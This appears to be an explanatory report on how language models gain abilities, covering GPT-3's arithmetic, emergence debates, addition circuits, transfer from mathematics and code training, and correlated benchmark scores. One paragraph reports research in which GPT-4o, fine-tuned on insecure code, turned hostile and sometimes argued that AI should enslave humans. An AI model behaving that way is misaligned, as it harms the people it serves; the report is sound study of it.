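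## Arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text

DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it described in the same year, only to predict text, but the model also learned to add. Although the sums were easy ones that any calculator gets right, GPT-3 drew attention partly because it had learned to do them as a by-product of its training.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type. Each prompt contained 50 solved examples followed by a new problem. The model got no further training, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

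| Adjustable connections | Two-digit sums right | Three-digit sums right |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 100% | 80.4% |

When its prompt included solved examples, GPT-3 got about 26% of four-digit sums, 9% of five-digit sums and 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Without the examples, it got 77% of two-digit sums and 34% of three-digit sums right.

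A model trained on a large part of the web might have seen the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems, written with either symbols or the words "plus" and "minus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers also looked like calculation mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. The search would have missed sums set out in tables, but tables are unlikely to have covered most of the million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000.

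GPT-3's design came from a narrower task, translation. GPT-3 is a Transformer, a type of neural network built around attention, the technique that AlphaFold 2 also uses. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations, just over two points above the previous best. Few people would have seen general ability in a gain that size. In English-to-French, the Transformer beat every earlier single model and took less than a quarter of the computation to train that the previous best one did. This was a better clue, because developers can make a design much bigger when it takes less computation to train.

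### Two readings of the sums

Brown and colleagues thought that, in doing arithmetic, GPT-3 was "attempting to perform the relevant computation". On this view, a network trained to predict enough text learns general skills, and a bigger network should learn more of them.

Others saw this arithmetic as shallow pattern matching. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), GPT-3 could add small numbers, and large ones that probably appear often in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321, but was generally poor at adding large numbers. Language models' accuracy at arithmetic also correlated closely with how often the numbers occurred in their training text. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares language models with a calculator, which needs no training. He cites a test in which ChatGPT got about 5% of five-digit multiplications right, while a model trained specifically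 for arithmetic got 85%.

Both readings may be right, for models of different sizes. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined multiplication in the Qwen2.5 models. The small models did clearly better on problems that were common in a large collection of web text. The larger ones seem to have learned something closer to a procedure, since they were more likely to miss by a multiple of ten up to 100, as people do in long multiplication, and carries hurt their accuracy more.

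Training on text also seems to make arithmetic easier to learn. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a version of GPT-3 scored 2% on an addition test. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it scored between 34% and 99.5%, depending on how the examples laid out the working. It did much better than networks trained from scratch on the same number of examples. Those networks were also far smaller, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from training on text.

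### Sudden or smooth

Accuracy on three-digit sums stayed below 1% in language models with up to 6.7 billion connections, then reached 80% at a larger size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected similar cases and used the term "emergent" for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of one model may give no warning that the next will have them.

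Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the scoring, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability p⁵:

| Each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
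| Whole answer right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 100% |

The top row rises by 10 points at each step. The bottom row rises by 5 points at the first step and by 41 at the last, so steady improvement in getting digits right looks like a sudden jump in getting answers right.

This explains only part of GPT-3's jump. If we estimate accuracy per digit from the three-digit scores, ignoring the fourth digit that some answers have, the smallest model got each digit right about 11% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The figure is 21% at 6.7 billion connections, 44% at 13 billion and 93% for GPT-3. Measured this way, the rise starts in smaller models, but most of it still comes between 6.7 billion connections and GPT-3. GPT-3 was also less accurate per digit on longer sums. If it had kept up 93% per digit on five-digit sums, it would have got about 70% of them right, but it got 9%.

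Defenders of emergence had other evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps in performance remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. It found that some abilities appear only once prediction error falls below a certain level, even when performance is scored on a continuous scale.

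It also warned that a smooth measure can improve when a model has learned nothing relevant. The Brier score, for example, penalises a model for putting probability on wrong answers. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of option A gets an average penalty of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% gets half that penalty, 0.75, even though it can't answer the questions either.

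*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a third explanation, that the apparent new abilities come from learning from examples in the prompt, combined with memory and knowledge of language. Examples helped GPT-3 a great deal, but size mattered too. On three-digit sums, GPT-3 scored 34% without examples, while the next largest model scored 8% with them.

Measuring accuracy per digit, as the sceptics advise, is still useful for forecasting, because that accuracy starts to improve before accuracy on whole answers does. But it only helps someone who has already thought to test the right skill. The dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly, which is separate from whether anyone trained for them. GPT-3's ability to unscramble words, for example, was also a by-product, but it grew fairly smoothly with model size.

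### How models add

Researchers can now look inside a model for its circuits, the connected parts that do a particular job, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two processes side by side:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 makes about 92.
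2. The other deals only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which the model has memorised, as people memorise their addition tables.

Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the standard school method. It had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, a different process from learning to add.

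The part of the model that handles "6 plus 9" also works in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this part with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. They chose their examples from the cases their method could explain, which were about a quarter of those they tried.

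*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found similar reuse in Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of one layer, help it add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. On some questions it got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the model had often reached the right sum (30 in this case) but failed to convert it to the right month.

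The neurons represent a number by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with ten positions, for example, moving 9 places forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 15. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had proposed a mechanism of this type. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that each favour the right answer, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for each digit position. These accounts may describe different models or different parts of the same process, and researchers have not yet combined them into a single account.

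*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared sums that a model reads as text with the same sums in pictures, and found limits to this sharing. The directions inside the network that control the answer for one format recovered only 53% of the effect when applied to the other, but a simple rotation and rescaling raised this to 91%. The model seems to arrange numbers in the same pattern for both formats but to store the pattern differently.

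Arithmetic and grammar share much less. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, traced circuits in five models. A model used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different ones to spell out the expression without calculating it. The arithmetic circuits were largely separate from those for matching verbs to subjects. They were also largely separate from those for working out sentence structure, even though that task resembles deciding which part of an expression to calculate first.

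So a model that gets better at addition may well get better at working with dates, timetables and accounts, but these experiments give no reason to expect its grammar or judgement to improve.

### Long sums today

Language models improved slowly at long arithmetic, and much of the gain came from letting them write out intermediate steps. In 2024 Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers and that o1, which reasons before it answers, struggled beyond nine digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

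*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and writing only the answer. Most still made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits, although models of that generation were winning medals in mathematics competitions. Some errors came from lining the numbers up wrongly. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, did better when the length was a multiple of three. Other errors came from wrongly carrying a 1, or failing to carry one, in columns that add up to 9 or 10.

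These carrying errors largely follow the same rule as the sceptics' example. If a model gets a fraction p of the columns that involve a carry wrong, it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 2% error rate, it has an 82% chance of getting ten right.

A model that can run code avoids most of this by writing a one-line program. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was by far the most accurate system in the test, and it failed only when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. Newer models do better too. In June 2026 an informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including those of two nine-digit numbers.

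Some of the old failures came from how models were trained, and small changes to the training could fix them. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that after standard training, networks of up to 12 layers got under 1% of four-digit multiplications correct because they did not learn to store partial results for later digits. It also reports that a two-layer network reached 99% with one addition to the training.

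### What the sums were evidence of

That two-layer network multiplies far better than GPT-3 did, yet nobody would take it as a sign of general ability. Arithmetic by itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people can build or train a narrow system to do it at any time.

GPT-3's arithmetic was better evidence because the same network could do many other tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. It answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. It removed stray symbols from words 67% of the time and used invented words in sentences after seeing a definition. People trying to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. This range would be very surprising if predicting text produced only narrow skills. But the skills all came from one model, so they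 are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

GPT-3 could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and it did little better than guessing on a hard test of whether one statement follows from another. Later language models still became broadly capable, even though they had trouble with long sums. Someone who had used arithmetic to track general ability would therefore have been too pessimistic for years.

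Arithmetic did have one advantage as a test, because memorisation is much easier to rule out than it is for translation or news writing. Anyone can generate thousands of new sums with certain answers, which let Brown and colleagues largely rule out memorisation.

Although nobody set out to teach GPT-3 to add, its training rewarded addition, because text is full of prices, dates and references that a network can predict better if it can add. Training on text does not similarly reward skills that text rarely involves, which may be why Gemini could hardly play 3D video games until Google DeepMind trained it on them.

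## Whether training on mathematics or code improves other abilities

The circuits inside language models suggest that better arithmetic should help with dates and accounts but not with grammar. Since 2025 researchers have tested such transfer more directly, mostly by training models on mathematics or code and measuring their scores in other subjects. Both subjects have many checkable tasks, so AI companies can use them for large-scale reinforcement learning. If training on them improved everything else, a jump in mathematics scores would be a strong sign of wider ability.

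Training on mathematics has usually improved coding and science, and training on code has often improved mathematics. Effects on law, medicine and everyday conversation have been small, inconsistent or negative. Much of the improvement seems to come from models making better use of abilities they already had.

### A model trained only on mathematics

For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with about 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The model had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, writing its own answers and earning a reward when the final answer was right. Another was trained to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The table shows each copy's scores out of 100.

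| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | |
| AIME 2024, school contest | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025, school contest | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500, mixed problems | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench, harder contests | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| *Other reasoning* | | | |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
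| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA, healthcare | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| *Non-reasoning* | | | |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval, spotting false statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model did better on every test. Its average rose from 30.2 to 51.0 on the other reasoning tests and from 45.7 to 53.2 on the non-reasoning tests. Training by imitation improved mathematics almost as much but lowered the non-reasoning average to 21.1.

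Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index:

gain on a test = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

index = average gain on other tests ÷ average gain in mathematics × 100%

The four mathematics gains for the copy trained with reinforcement learning are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. Its four non-reasoning gains are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. The index is 0.516 ÷ 1.759, or 29%, which looks like substantial transfer.

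Most of it comes from CoQA. Because the index divides by the starting score, a rise from 10 to 28 counts about 20 times as much as a rise from 68 to 74. Without CoQA, the index is about 5%. The planning test has a similar effect on the other reasoning tests, whose index falls from about 84% to 15% without it. (The paper gives 79.6% for all four, but its scores work out to 84%.)

### The same problems, a second time

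A later experiment suggests that most of the planning gain did not come from better planning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. In their tests, the model scored 54.3 on planning before this training and 66.1 after it. In the earlier study, it had scored only 10.7 before training. The two trained models scored almost the same, so the low starting score in the earlier study probably had more to do with how the test was run or marked than with an inability to plan.

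The CoQA score rose even more this time, from 11.8 to 53.6, but the score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and the score for spotting false statements fell from 35.8 to 29.1. With one different mathematics test, the formula gives a non-reasoning index of about 125% with CoQA and −1% without it. Because the index depends so heavily on one test, the separate scores are a better guide.

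Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size that had already been trained as an assistant. It improved less in mathematics, and its scores fell on 10 of the 14 tests in other subjects. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of those 14, including science, planning and using software tools. Since the training problems were the same, the effect of training on mathematics evidently depends a great deal on the model.

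### Eighteen models and three subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Huan and colleagues. They compared 18 openly available models, each trained by reinforcement learning on disclosed subjects, with the same models before that training. Across 16 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the rest.

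Results varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own subjects. In other subjects, three lost more than 20 points and one gained 24, and the median change was a loss of about 2.5 points. The models also differed in their training methods and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the subject.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Using the same settings, they trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 questions that required knowledge of other fields. None of the copies improved significantly overall on tests outside its own subject.

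Training on mathematics also improved coding. The reverse effect was weaker in this experiment, although the released models trained on code had gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Neither kind of training helped with the remaining tests, which covered law, finance, medicine and checking facts against tables, and both made the small model significantly worse at them. The copy trained on knowledge questions also did worse on those tests, but significantly better in mathematics.

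Some of the knowledge scores are hard to interpret. One released model, trained on finance, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test where the answer is yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would get about a third right, so a score of 3% suggests that the model wasn't giving its answers in the expected form. The drop is therefore very weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

### Why the two studies disagree

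The obvious difference is that Huan and colleagues' model was about nine times as large as the one Hu and colleagues trained. But when Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the released models, gains in the trained subjects grew more with size than gains in other subjects did. Size may still matter, but these results don't suggest that a bigger model would have closed the gap.

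The starting model is a more likely explanation. Hu and colleagues began with a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Huan and colleagues began with one that had not had this training, so practising mathematics could also teach it to work step by step and finish with a clear answer. Those habits help on many tests, but a model can learn them only once. Gemma fits this explanation, because it had already been trained as an assistant and gained little from the mathematics. But the starting model can't explain everything. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

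The studies also measured different things. Law and finance require facts that a mathematics problem doesn't contain, while Huan and colleagues' tests included programming and planning, where careful reasoning helps more. Hu and colleagues measured changes in percentage points and gave more weight to benchmarks with more questions, so a low starting score could not inflate their average the way CoQA inflated the index.

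### Practising and copying

The method of training on mathematics seems to matter as much as the amount. Huan and colleagues asked their trained copies of a model to write an email resigning from a job. The copy trained to imitate another model wrote a reply with 158 words or parts of words that the original model would have ranked differently, including many instances of "Wait" and "Maybe" from mathematical reasoning. The reply from the copy trained by reinforcement learning had 14. A model rewarded for its own answers only has to adjust them, whereas one trained to imitate another model may change how it writes about everything.

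The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refined this conclusion. The important factor was on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has written itself, whether the feedback comes from rewards or supervised learning.

Training a model to imitate worked solutions can also improve its other abilities, depending on the solutions. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching models mathematics. Training on short worked solutions raised one model's score on school word problems from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its scores on six of eight general reasoning tests. A larger model, LIMO, was trained on only 817 problems, with long solutions that included checks of their steps. Relative to its starting scores, it improved by 10% on graduate-level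 science questions and 12% on logic questions. LIMO also began to write longer answers in other subjects, so it had apparently learned to think for longer.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a method that combines practising and copying. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model rates each word in it:

rating = log(teacher's probability for the word ÷ student's probability)

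If the teacher assigns a word a 40% chance and the student assigns it 10%, the word gets a positive rating and training makes the student more likely to produce it. When teacher and student came from the same original model, training the student only on mathematics problems brought it close to the teacher's level in coding, and training it on code or science did the same for mathematics. When they came from different models, much less of the improvement carried over to other subjects.

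The mathematics problems were probably not the source of the coding skill, although the result looks like strong training transfer. Problems the teacher could never solve were as useful for training as ones it always solved. One teacher was worse than its student at science, and the student's science score fell below its starting point whether it trained on mathematics or on science. The student seems to have learned the teacher's general way of working, including its weaknesses, and the subject of the problems seems to have mattered little.

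### Teaching and unlocking

A model can improve after training because it has learned something new or because it uses existing abilities more reliably. Several results in mathematics suggest the second explanation. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 20 points on MATH500 after training on any one of four subjects. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model judging the answers, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as mathematics training did. Chat requests contain hardly any mathematics, so the model must have already had most of the necessary skill.

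This weakens the case that mathematics is a special source of general ability. Mathematics scores are also a poor test of transfer from other subjects, because almost any reinforcement learning can raise them in a model that has only been pretrained.

*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (MBZUAI, 2025) describes experiments with Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulations and tables. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on each subject separately and then on all of them together. Training on mathematics, code or science improved performance in the other two, but models improved at logic, simulation and tables only when they trained on those subjects directly. Training on only hard mathematics problems made models worse at easier tasks in other subjects.

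The researchers attribute this to pretraining text, which contains plenty of mathematics, code and science that reinforcement learning can bring out, but few logic puzzles of the kind they used. This would also explain why reinforcement learning on some types of question about probability and cause and effect has helped models with other types only when the models could already do some of the reasoning.

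Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how unlocking can help one subject and harm another. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Training changes which strategies a model prefers, and the change spreads to other problems in proportion to how similar the model finds them. For two strategies and one training problem, their result comes to:

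new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^similarity

Suppose mathematics training multiplies a model's odds of working step by step, rather than recalling an answer, by eight. On a new problem with a similarity of one third to the training problems, the odds are multiplied by the cube root of eight, which is two. A model that previously used each strategy half the time would now work step by step two thirds of the time. This helps if the problem needs working out and hurts if the answer is a fact to recall.

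To check whether training changes a model's strategies, the researchers compared its answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training. In samples of up to 16 answers per question, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not tried in its 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of 16 answers. Such strategies might be new, or the original model might just use them rarely.

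Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps show whether training lets it solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on those it could already solve. With one attempt per problem on AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's score from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the original model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 25, so training had made success more common without widening the range of problems the model could solve. Training can also widen that range. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% before training to 51% after it. The Guru experiments showed a similar expansion on a logic puzzle.

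### Code during pretraining

All these experiments trained models that had already been pretrained. Many researchers have also believed that code in the pretraining text improves reasoning generally, and code typically makes up 10% to 30% of that text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by pretraining models from scratch on a collection of about ten trillion words and word fragments, with and without programs. When they removed the programs, they added more of everything else to keep the total the same.

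The models trained on code were much better at programming, but they scored 14% lower on average in mathematics. Their scores were 23% lower on a standard set of contest problems and 47% lower on harder ones, but almost the same on school word problems. Including mathematics in the training data raised scores on one set of competitive programming problems by 37%, but lowered them by 17% on a test of predicting what short programs do.

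Removing the code left room for more mathematics, so the experiment compares code with the extra mathematics that replaced it. The results therefore don't mean that training on code makes a model worse at mathematics. A developer with a fixed training budget needs this comparison, but it can't show whether adding code without removing anything else would help.

Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies found wider benefits because they defined code more broadly. One counted formatted web pages as code, and these contain a lot of ordinary knowledge. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept pages that mix code with explanations. They then used a program trained to recognise code to find structured mathematics texts with explicit steps and subgoals. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with these texts raised scores on the harder contest problems by 48%, but lowered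 scores on school word problems by 6% and on programming by about 1%. The benefits in the earlier studies may therefore have come more from clearly laid-out reasoning than from programming itself.

### Training on games

Training on games did little to help Gato play an unfamiliar Atari game, and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each board game. Language models have gained more from games. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model that could read text and images on simple games such as Snake improved its reasoning about pictures and its play on Atari games it had never played.

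In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on mathematics and code. They turned games into grids of text symbols, then trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. They tested the original model and the three copies on 3,100 puzzles of 31 kinds, including algebra, geometry and graphs. The original model got 56.0% right, the copy trained on code 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%.

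The lead over mathematics is too small to show that training on games works better. There was only one training run of each kind, and the mathematics run used just 100 problems. The gain over the original model is more convincing, and in a separate comparison it remained when the researchers left out puzzles that were themselves games. But scores on mathematics contests barely changed, from 78.6% to 78.4%, and neither of two tests of repairing real software showed a clear change.

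SIMA 2 got worse at coding, mathematics and science after game training that relied mostly on recordings of people playing, whereas the *GlyphBench* model learned from its own games. This is consistent with the finding that on-policy training does less damage, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

A game can also reward tricks that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that rewarding a model only for winning does not favour reasoning that would work on other problems. Its method adds rewards for more abstract reasoning, and the paper reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and coding. Those gains are evidence for training on games with added rewards meant to encourage transfer, rather than for training on games alone.

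### When narrow training changes conduct

Narrow training can have a much broader effect on how a model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent bad intent mattered more than the code. Mathematics training can have milder side effects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score on one test of refusing harmful requests fell from 74.0 to 66.3. But GPT-4o could already write hostile answers, and the insecure-code training made it more likely to do so without making it better at anything else.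 A broad change in conduct therefore isn't evidence that skills spread equally far, although it is a reason to retest a model's behaviour after even narrow training.

### Comparing models with people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models generalise far worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expected the second student to have the better career, and thought models resembled the first because companies train them on huge numbers of contest problems. This would explain how a model can excel in contests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary programming.

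Training a small model on 40,000 mathematics or coding problems did not help it with law or medicine, which supports this view. So does the evidence that training on a few problems can bring out skills a model already had, since much of the apparent broad learning depends on earlier training on an enormous amount of text. However, none of these experiments gave people the same lessons and tests, and a person who solved 40,000 mathematics problems might not learn much law either.

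The strongest evidence against Sutskever came later, from ARC-AGI-3. With the extra memory, GPT-6 Astra completed most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always need far more practice than people to handle something new. Someone who agrees with Sutskever could reply that counting moves leaves out Astra's pretraining, so the disagreement is partly about whether to count pretraining. Models still need much more training than people to become broadly capable, but once trained, they can adapt quickly to at least some new tasks.

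The results of the experiments on mathematics and code may also not apply to systems like Astra. Most of the experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of these models came from the Qwen family, whose results differed from Gemma's. Many of the training runs were also short, whereas a leading company may train a model for far longer and on many subjects.

A leading model has already learned to reason at length and present its answers clearly, so more mathematics training may bring fewer easy gains elsewhere. But the model may also have more general skills for the training to strengthen, which could make the gains larger. A company could test this by training two copies of a leading model identically, except for extra mathematics in one, and comparing their performance on law, medicine and other unrelated work.

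## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Outsiders can't train two copies of a leading company's model, but they can compare the published scores of hundreds of models. A model that beats another at coding usually beats it at science and mathematics too, and scores on most benchmarks have risen together for years. This can happen even if no skill carries over from one subject to another, so a gain on one benchmark isn't necessarily a gain in everything.

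### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

Consider four invented models with scores on three benchmarks:

| Model | Coding | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 55 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly in step). In this table, coding correlates at 0.8 with both law and medicine, and law correlates at 0.6 with medicine.

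Principal component analysis gives a simpler description of such a table. It rescales the columns so that scores are equally spread out in each, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 82% of the variation here, so one number per model captures most of the information in the three scores. When a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, and every benchmark counts positively towards it, researchers call it a general factor. Some use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark and so gives somewhat different percentages.

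The size of the first component follows almost entirely from the correlations. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation, r, then

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Each rescaled column has a variance of 1 (variance is the usual measure of spread), so the k columns have a total variance of k. Their sum has variance k + k(k − 1)r, because each column contributes 1 and its correlation with each of the others contributes r. By convention the squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each column has a weight of 1/√k. This divides the variance of the sum by k, leaving 1 + (k − 1)r out of the total of k.

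*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 and found that the first principal component held 79.4% of the variation. This is close to the 81% it would hold if every pair of benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.79, so the large component restates the correlations rather than adding a new finding. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. Even if the scores were unrelated, the first component would hold 8% of the variation with twelve benchmarks and 25% with four, so a high percentage means less when it comes from a short list.

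### How strong the pattern is

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between people's test scores is about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The paper looked for the same pattern in language models, starting with 3,862 models from a public website and cutting the list to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. Scores on all twelve tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as models grew.

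Later studies found much the same. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If skills were mostly separate, we would expect a much bigger gap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

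Scores also rise together, though less strongly, on tests of understanding physical space, a skill that matters for robots. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), twelve such benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.49 across 51 models, and the first component accounted for 55% of the variation. That component had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' results on nine benchmarks unrelated to robots. Some of the remaining agreement came from benchmarks that test nearly the same thing. For example, two of the twelve ask a model to point to a place in a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.86. A list with many overlapping tests will produce a larger general factor than a varied one.

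A general factor is also different from general ability. Correlations depend only on how models compare with one another, so if every model in the invented table scored 30 points lower in medicine, the general factor would be exactly as strong. Language models can therefore have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, if most models share the same profile, such as being good at science questions and bad at reading diagrams, and differ mainly in how advanced they are. The *ADELE technical blog* overlooks this when it argues that it is inconsistent to believe both. Its stronger objection is that researchers have found different numbers of factors because they used different models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

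### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Every model has one number for its capability, and every benchmark has one for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

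A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

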